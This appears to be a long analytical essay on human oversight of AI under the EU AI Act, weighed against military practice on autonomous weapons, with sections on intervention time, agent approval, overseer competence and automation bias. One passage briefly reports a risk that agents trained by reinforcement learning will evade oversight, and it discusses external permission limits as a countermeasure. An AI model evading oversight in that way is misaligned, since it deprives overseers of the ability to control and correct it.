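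Suppose a machine develops a fault and a warning appears on the overseer's screen. The overseer needs 5 seconds to notice it, 10 to understand it and 5 to decide, and the machine then takes 1 second to halt:

5 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 21 seconds

If the harm becomes irreversible after 8 seconds, the overseer cannot prevent it. A better stop button would save at most 1 second. The table shows what other changes might achieve.

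| Arrangement | Notice | Understand | Decide | Halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on the screen | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 21 s |
| Loud alarm | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 17 s |
| Loud alarm that names the fault | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 11 s |
| Loud alarm, with orders to press stop every time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 s |
| Machine halts itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 s |

Only two of these arrangements take less than 8 seconds, and neither leaves the overseer anything to judge. An overseer with orders to stop the machine at every alarm resembles the person in the room with the light bulb, except that each press stops a machine instead of firing a weapon. That may be acceptable if needless stops do little harm and the machine is in fact safe once stopped, but a machine that halts itself does the same job faster. People then exercise judgement beforehand, when they decide what should trigger the halt.

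Another solution is to delay the harm. If a bank's software holds each payment for 30 seconds before sending it, an overseer who needs 21 seconds has time to cancel it. The delay must allow for slow reactions as well as average ones. If the overseer's total time is normally distributed with a mean of 21 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, a 25-second delay will be too short in about one case in five.

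A personnel officer has far more time to reverse a rejected job application, up to three weeks if the supermarket chain keeps the vacancy open that long. But the officer may not notice the mistake, because no alarm sounds when the program rejects a good applicant. Pressing stop would prevent further rejections but would not restore the application. The most important power in hiring is therefore to reverse an output, whereas for a ventilator it is to interrupt the system. Once the chain has given the job to someone else, the officer can correct the record but can no longer offer the applicant that job.

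Article 14 sets no time limit for intervening in, overriding or halting a system. Paragraph 1 requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", which specifies when oversight must be possible but not how quickly it must work. The weapons text includes the word "timely" but gives no figure.

Article 14 still implies a time limit. Human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and a stop that always comes after irreversible harm does neither. The limit depends on how fast each system can do harm, so the same figure would not suit both ventilators and hiring programs. But an authority could ask a provider how quickly the harm becomes irreversible and how long overseers took to stop the system in tests. If the harm became irreversible after 8 seconds and overseers took 21 seconds to stop the system, the provider could not rely on the stop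 button to prevent that harm. The 1996 mine protocol shows that lawmakers can set such figures for a particular type of product.

### Agents that have already acted

An officer can review a credit tool's refusal before it takes effect, but an AI agent may carry out its own decisions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that send emails, make payments and change databases with little human involvement in the intermediate steps. One of its examples is a recruitment agent, a high-risk system that ranks candidates, arranges interviews and drafts rejections. If the supermarket chain also lets the agent send the rejections, its officers can no longer disregard them. They can withdraw a rejection by writing to the applicant, who may already have taken another job.

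The obvious remedy is to require the agent to get approval before it acts. Nannini and colleagues note that some agents need confirmation for every action, while others carry out many steps alone. Approval removes two items from the time budget, because the agent alerts the officer and waits for an answer. But it takes a lot of the officer's time. Suppose the recruitment agent performs 10 actions for each of 400 applicants, and an officer needs one minute to check each action. Approving all 4,000 actions would take about 67 hours, while reading the 400 applications without an agent, at five minutes each, would take about 33.

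Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent. They also describe a harm that someone reviewing each action would miss. In their example, a research leader's agent declines meetings for her, each time for a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on her students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She considers mentoring them an important part of her job and would object to the pattern, but she could have approved each refusal without noticing it.

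Under their proposal, the agent would hand a matter back to her when it is uncertain, the situation is new, the stakes are high, or its actions begin to drift over time. She could, for instance, require it to ask her before refusing a third student in one week. The American directive similarly requires a weapon to stop or request human input when it cannot stay within its limits.

Baum and colleagues present such rules as a complement to intervention. Article 14 supports that position, because points (d) and (e) require that overseers be able to override and interrupt a system while it is in use, however good the rules they gave it beforehand.

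The chain could combine the two by sorting the agent's actions by how easily they can be undone. The agent could read, score and draft freely, since none of that leaves the office. It could hold rejections for two days so that an officer can cancel them. If it sent only one message to each applicant, an officer could even approve all 400 in under seven hours. To sort the actions, someone must first know what they are. Nannini and colleagues consider it the provider's basic task to make a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

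An instruction to ask first is a weak safeguard if the agent can ignore it. Nannini and colleagues mention a risk that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, will evade oversight. They also discuss restricting an agent's permissions outside the language model that drives it. For example, the chain's mail server could block any rejection that lacks an officer's approval, whatever the agent attempts. Baum and colleagues also hold that rules are only intentions unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to them.

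Stopping an agent can also leave its work half done. If the recruitment agent has cancelled forty interviews but has not yet sent the new times, an officer who halts it leaves forty candidates without an appointment. To halt in a safe state, the agent would have to finish or undo the step it has begun, or give the officer a list of what remains.

Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This conclusion seems right for Article 14(4)(d) and (e), because an overseer who cannot find out what the agent has done does not know which actions to reverse.

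## The overseer's competence, training and authority

An officer who can see and undo everything a recruitment agent has done may still leave a mistake in place because they do not recognise it, do not have time to look for it, or worry about what their boss will say if another vacancy stays open.

Competence is the ability to recognise a wrong output and know what to do about it. Training is how a person acquires that ability for a particular system and keeps it. Authority is the power to change the outcome without first having to persuade somebody else. Any of these can fail while the others are intact, and so can the time to use them:

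- An analyst at the supermarket chain knows the ranking program well and quickly spots a wrongly rejected applicant, but company policy forbids the analyst to overrule the program.
- A store manager may overrule any ranking but cannot tell a good application from a bad one.
- A personnel officer with twenty years' experience reads applications well, but nobody has explained that the program misreads new diplomas.
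- Another officer has the skill, the training and the power to overrule, but only thirty seconds per application.

The effects multiply, so the overseer corrects r × c × a of all errors, where r is the share of rejections they have time to read properly, c is the share of errors they recognise among those, and a is the share of recognised errors they are free to correct. The table applies this formula to 20 wrong rejections, using invented values.

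| Overseer | r | c | a | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who may not overrule | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager without the skill | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qualified officer without time | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Officer at 80 per cent on all three | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | About 10 |

An officer who does fairly well on every count still misses half the errors. The manager's result is worse than it looks, because someone who can't recognise errors will probably also overturn correct rejections.

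### How armed forces prepare an operator

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for training, doctrine (an armed force's official guidance on how to fight) and procedures "applicable to the system in question". For a ship's missile defence, these might include details that a general course on AI would not cover. Training might explain how the computer classifies slow aircraft, doctrine might set out when to use the automatic mode, and procedures might specify whom the officer on watch must call before changing the mode.

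The current directive is more specific about what people must learn, since the words "applicable to the system in question" were not in the corresponding passage of the earlier version, as amended by the Department of Defense (2017). It is also more modest about what the learning achieves. The earlier version said that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that the weapons perform properly, whereas the current one says they are expected to provide "sufficient confidence".

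According to the Department of Defense's summary of the policy, the directive requires everyone who authorises or directs the use of such weapons, or operates them, to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS is just as broad. It calls for guidance, training and instructions for operators and everyone else in the responsible chain of command, and says the training should cover policies and procedures as well as the weapon itself.

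Officers get their authority from the chain of command. The officer on watch can order the system off because the captain has delegated that power and the crew must obey. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, commanders must also make sure that their subordinates know their legal obligations, and states must make legal advisers available to commanders. IHL binds individuals directly, as stated in the GGE's text, so an officer who recognises an airliner has a legal reason to hold fire that doesn't depend on the navy's approval. International law also obliges subordinates to refuse a manifestly unlawful order.

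Rank can also discourage dissent. A junior officer may hesitate to switch off a system that the captain has just switched on, and training can make this worse. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the American Patriot air defence system for the army, criticised training that drilled crews in routines instead of developing their judgement. Those crews had ranks, manuals and a chain of command, but Patriots still shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

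Doctrine can also change to require less of people. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. Its new chapter on the future describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", though a Pentagon official insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 wording may therefore not last.

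Still, the armed forces treat trained people as part of what they have to supply. In a memorandum on defences against drones, signed on 28 September 2026, the American defence secretary told the department not to count the delivery of a system as a success until operators can use it lawfully and safely. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the right personnel, policies, permissions and training as requirements for this. The army is also expanding its career fields for unmanned systems, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so a soldier can make a career of running these machines, while few personnel officers will ever specialise in overseeing a ranking program.

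### What Article 26(2) requires

The AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The first three qualities also appear in the weapons debate, and the Act adds support.

EU workplace law already required employers to train workers who use dangerous equipment and to restrict the equipment to the people assigned to use it. Extending that idea to software would produce something like Article 26(2), so the article's resemblance to military practice does not show that the drafters copied it.

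"Necessary" presumably means necessary for overseeing the particular system effectively. The chain could not give the job to someone who has never read a CV, or forbid its officers to overrule the program. Beyond such clear cases, the Act leaves four matters open:

- **Qualifications.** The Act names no degree, experience or minimum number of training hours. Recital 91, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, mentions "an adequate level of AI literacy" but does not define it.
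- **Certification.** No outside body has to examine the overseer, and the deployer judges its own staff.
- **Workload.** The Act sets no maximum number of cases per hour and no minimum time per case.
- **Protection from reprisal.** Nothing in Article 26 expressly prevents an employer from cutting the bonus of an officer who overrules the program too often.

The word "support" is the best basis for a rule on workload, because an officer who needs five minutes per application and gets thirty seconds lacks necessary support. A regulator could similarly base a rule against reprisals on the word "authority", since people who expect to be punished for using a power don't fully have it.

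The Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of its rules, so an officer who tells the authorities that the chain forbids overruling has some protection. One who overrules forty rankings in a month without reporting anything would have to rely on ordinary employment law. EU law does protect intervention itself in workplace safety. Under the 1989 framework directive, an employer may not penalise workers who act against a serious and immediate danger when they can't reach a superior, unless they were careless or negligent. This would protect a factory worker who stops a robot, but it would hardly help an officer who stops a program from rejecting applicants.

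### The deployer's freedom to organise

Article 26(3) widens the gaps by leaving the deployer free to organise its own resources. The chain may appoint one full-time overseer or twenty store managers who each spend an hour a week on the task. It may hire an outside contractor, because Article 26(2) refers to natural persons rather than employees. It may decide who reports to whom, and whether overseers also have targets for filling vacancies quickly.

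Some of this freedom is sensible, since a chain with 300 stores and a bakery with one shop cannot organise oversight in the same way. But if the chain spreads the work among twenty managers, all twenty need to be competent. A target for filling vacancies also deserves suspicion, because it penalises the officer for using a power they formally hold: each rejection they overrule adds another interview and more delay.

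The navy differs partly because of the law. It is also free to arrange its watches, but the officer on watch has personal legal duties that a roster cannot remove. Article 26 places its duties only on the deployer. The personnel officer has no independent duty under the Act to correct a wrong rejection, and so cannot tell a manager that the law requires them to correct it.

### AI literacy before and after the Omnibus

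A separate rule on knowledge, Article 4, covers nearly everyone who uses AI at work, whether or not the system is high-risk. The original version, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), applied from February 2025 and required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* explains that the rule never required exams or certificates. However, Travers Smith's *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement* reports the Commission's view that merely asking staff to read the instructions for use may often be insufficient.

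The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the companies' duty with encouragement. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* treated that as a proposed end to the mandatory rule. Parliament and the Council settled on something in between:

| Version | What companies must do | What an authority can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Act of 2024 | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, a sufficient level of literacy | Did the company do its best to reach a sufficient level? |
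| Proposal of November 2025 | Nothing binding | Nothing |
| Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of literacy | Did the company take suitable measures? |

The final text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adds that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still take account of what their staff already know, the context of use and the people on whom they will use the system. The lawmakers reasoned that the stricter rule did not suit every company and burdened small ones most. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the result an obligation of means, which requires effort rather than a particular outcome, and contrasts it with a purely voluntary model. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) likewise welcomes that literacy remains mandatory, though AI Campus offers courses on the subject and so has an interest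 in saying this.

The old rule already required only a company's best effort, so the change from "ensure" to "support" is smaller than it sounds. But the new text drops the target for how much staff should know. An authority could previously object that staff who had taken a course still knew too little, but the company can now answer that it provided a suitable course.

The Omnibus did not change Article 26(2). Its amendments skip from Article 25 to Article 27, and the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* has the same sentence as before. An overseer of a high-risk system must therefore still have the necessary competence, whatever Article 4 now says about staff in general. A deployer could not defend appointing an incompetent overseer by citing the new sentence about guarantees, because that sentence limits only the obligation in Article 4.

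The Omnibus postponed Article 26(2) along with the other high-risk duties. Until Article 26(2) applies, the weakened Article 4 is the Act's only general rule on what a personnel officer should know. For machinery, the Commission must carry over the requirement of human oversight by design into machinery law, but it need not carry over the deployer's duty to choose competent people. The Commission's new power to limit parts of the Act for other Annex I products does not extend to Article 26.

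The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. VDE, a German technical association, expected guidelines on some deployer duties in 2026. The guidelines could explain what "necessary" support includes.

### What happens when overseers are busy or afraid

Researchers have studied the accuracy of overseers' judgments far more often than whether overseers have time to judge or dare to disagree. The most useful field studies on the last two questions are older than the AI Act.

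In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019) says that the clerks lacked time, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed the program to be objective. The low rate alone can't show whether the program was accurate, because clerks would have little reason to overrule an accurate program, while those who feared their supervisors would accept its mistakes too.

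Laboratory experiments show the effect of workload most clearly. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers watch an automated monitoring system in a simulated cockpit while they also steered and managed fuel. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, the volunteers became poor at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes. They noticed failures very well when monitoring was their only task. A store manager who oversees the ranking program while handling deliveries and staff rotas resembles the busy volunteers, although reviewing applications is a different task from watching dials.

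More freedom to overrule does not always improve decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 companies that introduced a test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs and let managers depart from it. The more often managers departed from the test, the less time their hires tended to stay in the job, even though the managers had met the applicants and so had information the test lacked. Time in the job is a narrow measure, because a worker who leaves early may have been the fairer choice. Even so, the finding is a reason to be wary of giving overseers authority without the competence to use it.

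A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania had better results. Its call workers used a program that estimated the risk to a child, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records. The results probably differ partly because a score distorted by a fault may clash visibly with the records, whereas a manager who departs from a hiring test may be acting on a hunch about an ordinary applicant.

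Competence can also fade. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of examinations done *without* AI afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If the fall does reflect lost skill, a deployer cannot rely only on an assessment of competence made when the overseer was appointed.

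It is also unclear what training works, so legislators who required forty hours of it would still have to guess what it should cover. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, quotes Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, who points out that judges have long legal training but that there is little research on how to improve their use of AI advice.

### Is there an institution behind the words?

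Critics could say that the AI Act uses the military's terms without the institution that gives them meaning. A navy trains its officers for years, promotes them on their record, gives them lawful authority over others and provides legal advice. Article 26(2) requires a competent person with authority but leaves employers to find that person themselves.

Defenders can reply that other institutions do this work. Doctors need a licence, pilots need a licence and regular checks in a simulator, and banks answer to supervisors. On this view the Act should not duplicate rules that suit each profession better than a general law could. How far the reply holds depends on the job:

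| Overseer | Who checks competence? | What limits the workload? | Does Article 26(2) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | The licensing authority, with regular retesting | Legal limits on flying hours | Not to AI built into the aircraft |
| Hospital doctor | The licensing body, mainly for medicine | Limits on working hours, not on cases | Yes, for high-risk devices |
| Loan officer | Mostly the bank | General working-time law | Yes |
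| Personnel officer | The employer | General working-time law | Yes |

Aviation comes closest to the military model. EU rules cap a pilot's flying time at 900 hours in a calendar year, and a 2014 regulation protects aviation staff from reprisals by their employer when they report safety incidents. But most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Future aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for the system itself, but Article 26 is not one of those, so the sector with the strongest institution doesn't depend on Article 26(2).

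In medicine the reply is about half right. A doctor's licence shows that they can assess a patient, and their professional duties to the patient give them their own reason to disagree with a machine. But the licence doesn't show that they know where a particular AI system fails, and a hospital can comply with every limit on working hours while giving a radiologist too many scans per hour.

Article 26 lets banks meet the duty to monitor a system by complying with financial rules on internal governance, and lets them keep the system's logs with their other records. It makes no such exception for the choice of overseers. EU law requires lenders' staff to have adequate knowledge of the credit they sell, but a loan officer may have that knowledge without knowing how to tell when a credit tool is wrong.

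The criticism is right for hiring. EU law doesn't require personnel officers to hold a licence, no professional body supervises their work, and applicants, who lose the most from a bad rejection, have no say in who oversees the program. The Commission's guidelines could help by treating the time an overseer has for each case as part of "support" and by advising deployers to state in writing that the overseer can overrule the program. An authority could then compare that document with what happens to officers who use this power.

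## Automation bias

Written authority to overrule the ranking program does not help an applicant if the personnel officer trusts the program too much to use that authority. This is automation bias, and it can affect an overseer who has the skill, time and authority to correct a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting errors into two types. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a naval officer overlooks an incoming missile that the computer has not flagged. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a loan officer refuses a good borrower because the credit tool gave a low score.

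### When trust is too much

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies. Following a machine is often sensible. Suppose a credit tool misjudges 2 applicants in 100 and a loan officer working alone would misjudge 10. An officer who adopts every output makes 2 mistakes instead of 10, and those 2 are not evidence of bias. The officer would show bias by accepting a refusal based on a low income when a payslip on the desk shows a higher one.

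It is hard to tell from a single decision whether an officer showed automation bias. An officer who reads the whole file and still accepts the system's wrong refusal has made an ordinary mistake, while one who never opens the file may be biased even if the refusal was right. Better evidence comes from how people check outputs over many cases, and from whether they would have caught the same errors without the system.

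A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 500 outputs and found them all correct is likely to see further checking as a waste of time.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that the system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a descending military aircraft. On either account, the crew would have done better to trust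 the system's data.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The standard military example of trusting a machine too much is from 23 March 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They sent the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

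The board found several causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, without the pilots knowing.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
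- Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the board found that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence, and waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had been a missile.

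The crew made an error of commission, but it is less clear that they were biased. Their only independent check, the identification signal, seemed to confirm what the computer showed. It was mostly the army that trusted the system too much, because it had taught its crews to believe a classification it had not adapted to the war they were fighting. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe the Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

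On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that the operators had only ordered their launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report whose summary appeared in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between Patriot and other air defences, and a largely automatic way of operating that taught operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved only nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. The board estimated that, with up to 60 Patriot units operating, the system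 could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which is enough that even a one-in-a-million error will probably kill someone.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. That support is essential because an operator who has watched many correct classifications will find it hard to notice a wrong one. More control without better displays might have changed little.

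### Mitigation in one text, awareness in the other

Both the weapons text and the AI Act name automation bias, but they ask for different things:

| | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 | Article 14(4)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | States | Providers |
| Aim | To "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | To enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely |
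| Stage | Before deployment and throughout the weapon's life | When the provider supplies the system |
| Force | "Should", in a text that binds nobody | "Shall", in a law that applies from December 2027 at the earliest |

An earlier draft of the weapons text, quoted by Kahn and colleagues and dated May 2025, asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. The December wording added prevention but dropped detection, although nobody can tell whether measures against the bias work without detecting it. A separate political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, relies on training to lower the risk.

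The clause probably survived in the final report of September 2026. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias, and its later list of what the group had cut did not include them. In March, Stop Killer Robots had called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control, so campaigners would have had reason to object if the clause had been cut.

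Article 14(4)(b) applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as a ranking program does. The clause was in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also quote a European Parliament opinion that cited experiments on excessive trust in AI and called for safe design and training to "overcome" it. That goal is much more ambitious than the clause's, which is for the people overseeing a system to remain aware of the bias.

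Knowing about a bias does not remove it. A personnel officer may sincerely agree that people trust computers too much and then accept the next forty rankings without checking them. Focusing on awareness also leaves out measures that work without it. If the supermarket chain halves the number of applications each officer reviews, the officers will probably check more carefully, whether or not anyone has told them about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore object that the clause unnecessarily limits the possible remedies.

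The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes, since the deployer decides workload and training. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it can plausibly be read as giving the deployer a duty of awareness too, to the extent that it controls the causes. Their reading makes sense, because an officer who cannot resist the program's advice is hardly competent to oversee it.

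Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to put a notice in the manual. On a literal reading, a sentence such as "users may over-rely on this system" would be enough. But they argue that Article 14 as a whole demands *effective* oversight, so a provider has to find out whether its measures make people aware of the bias, and should also take measures that reduce it. The argument is sound, but the duty to reduce the bias then comes from the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, and point (b) alone adds little more than the notice.

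### Proving it

A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority would first have to show a breach, which is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong decision proves little, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that researchers would need many decisions to establish a bias. They also expect that re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much, and they consider expert testimony the most practical evidence. An expert could examine what the officers had been told about the bias, or look at the time stamps in the system's log. If an officer confirmed 200 rejections at four seconds each, the log would be enough to conclude that they had not read the applications.

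The right decision can also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider promises that its hiring system will select every group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75 per cent of the men's, which fails the provider's test. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an employer might reasonably conclude that the process was fair. An officer who accepts the list may have been careless or may have judged the numbers too small to matter.

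The clause does not apply to some systems. Under Article 6(3), a system for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers software that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper review. A school might use such software to flag marks that differ from a teacher's usual marking. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can undermine this condition, since a teacher who sees the flag may change a mark that was right. The provider itself decides whether the exception applies. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the ranking program would still be high-risk.

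An overseer's awareness of automation bias does not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice asked whether a lender's decision drew heavily on a credit score, not whether a person had formally signed it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank could therefore comply with Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

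### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on a military task, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

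Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from an AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. If this pattern is real, a short introductory course could make overseers trust a system more than they would with no course.

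Changing an answer does not necessarily show bias, however. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the 5 practice rounds, little better than chance, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment is better evidence of what makes people rely on AI than of how often they rely on it wrongly.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the bias. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They isolated automation bias by looking at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer. Members of the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of these rounds, even though they had already given their own answer.

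The cadets relied on advice less than the public did, changing 14 per cent of their answers compared with 23 per cent. (Another count in the paper gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, roughly the same ratio.) Their reliance also depended on what they were told about the adviser, as justified reliance should. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

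The difference may come from military training or from skill at the task. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, and someone who can already identify the aircraft needs less advice. The cadets were also volunteers, and news about AI in the three years between the two surveys may have affected the answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training caused the result.

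A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is more directly relevant to the AI Act. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those who had the fair system made less biased decisions, though these still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

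The result is a problem for Article 14, because people like these will be the overseers. They were not necessarily inattentive, since someone who judges one applicant at a time can hardly see a pattern of discrimination. If that is why they missed it, awareness of automation bias would not have helped them. They would have needed a display of how the system's recommendations differed between men and women.

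### Training, warnings and friction

*Check the Box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of warning on 93 people who used an AI dashboard to preselect job applicants. Telling people that the system could make errors led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more chose more suitable applicants. Reminding them that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. The first warning's effect on behaviour modestly supports Article 14(4)(b), but the sample was small, and an effect seen in one session may fade over a year of mostly correct rankings.

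Training also has limits. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others. Because every doctor had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that bad advice still had a large effect on trained doctors.

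Friction means making it harder to accept an output without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several forms of it on 199 people, such as having them decide before they saw the AI's advice or wait for it to appear. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective forms least, which gives software vendors a reason to leave them out.

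Making it harder to overrule an AI can increase automation bias. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling images. They accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged than when flagging was enough. In many office systems, similarly, accepting an output takes one click but overruling it requires a written justification. A provider could instead ask for a short reason when the officer *accepts* a doubtful rejection.

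A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, concludes that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. For a ranking program, that would mean having the officer score some applications before seeing the program's scores. Adding a second officer may not help if both have seen the same ranking.

### When correcting makes things worse

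Remedies for automation bias have a cost, because people who distrust a machine also overrule it when it is right. Suppose a system errs in 2 of 100 cases. The overseer corrects 30 per cent of those errors but also overrides 3 per cent of the 98 correct outputs:

2 × 0.70 + 98 × 0.03 = 1.40 + 2.94 = 4.34

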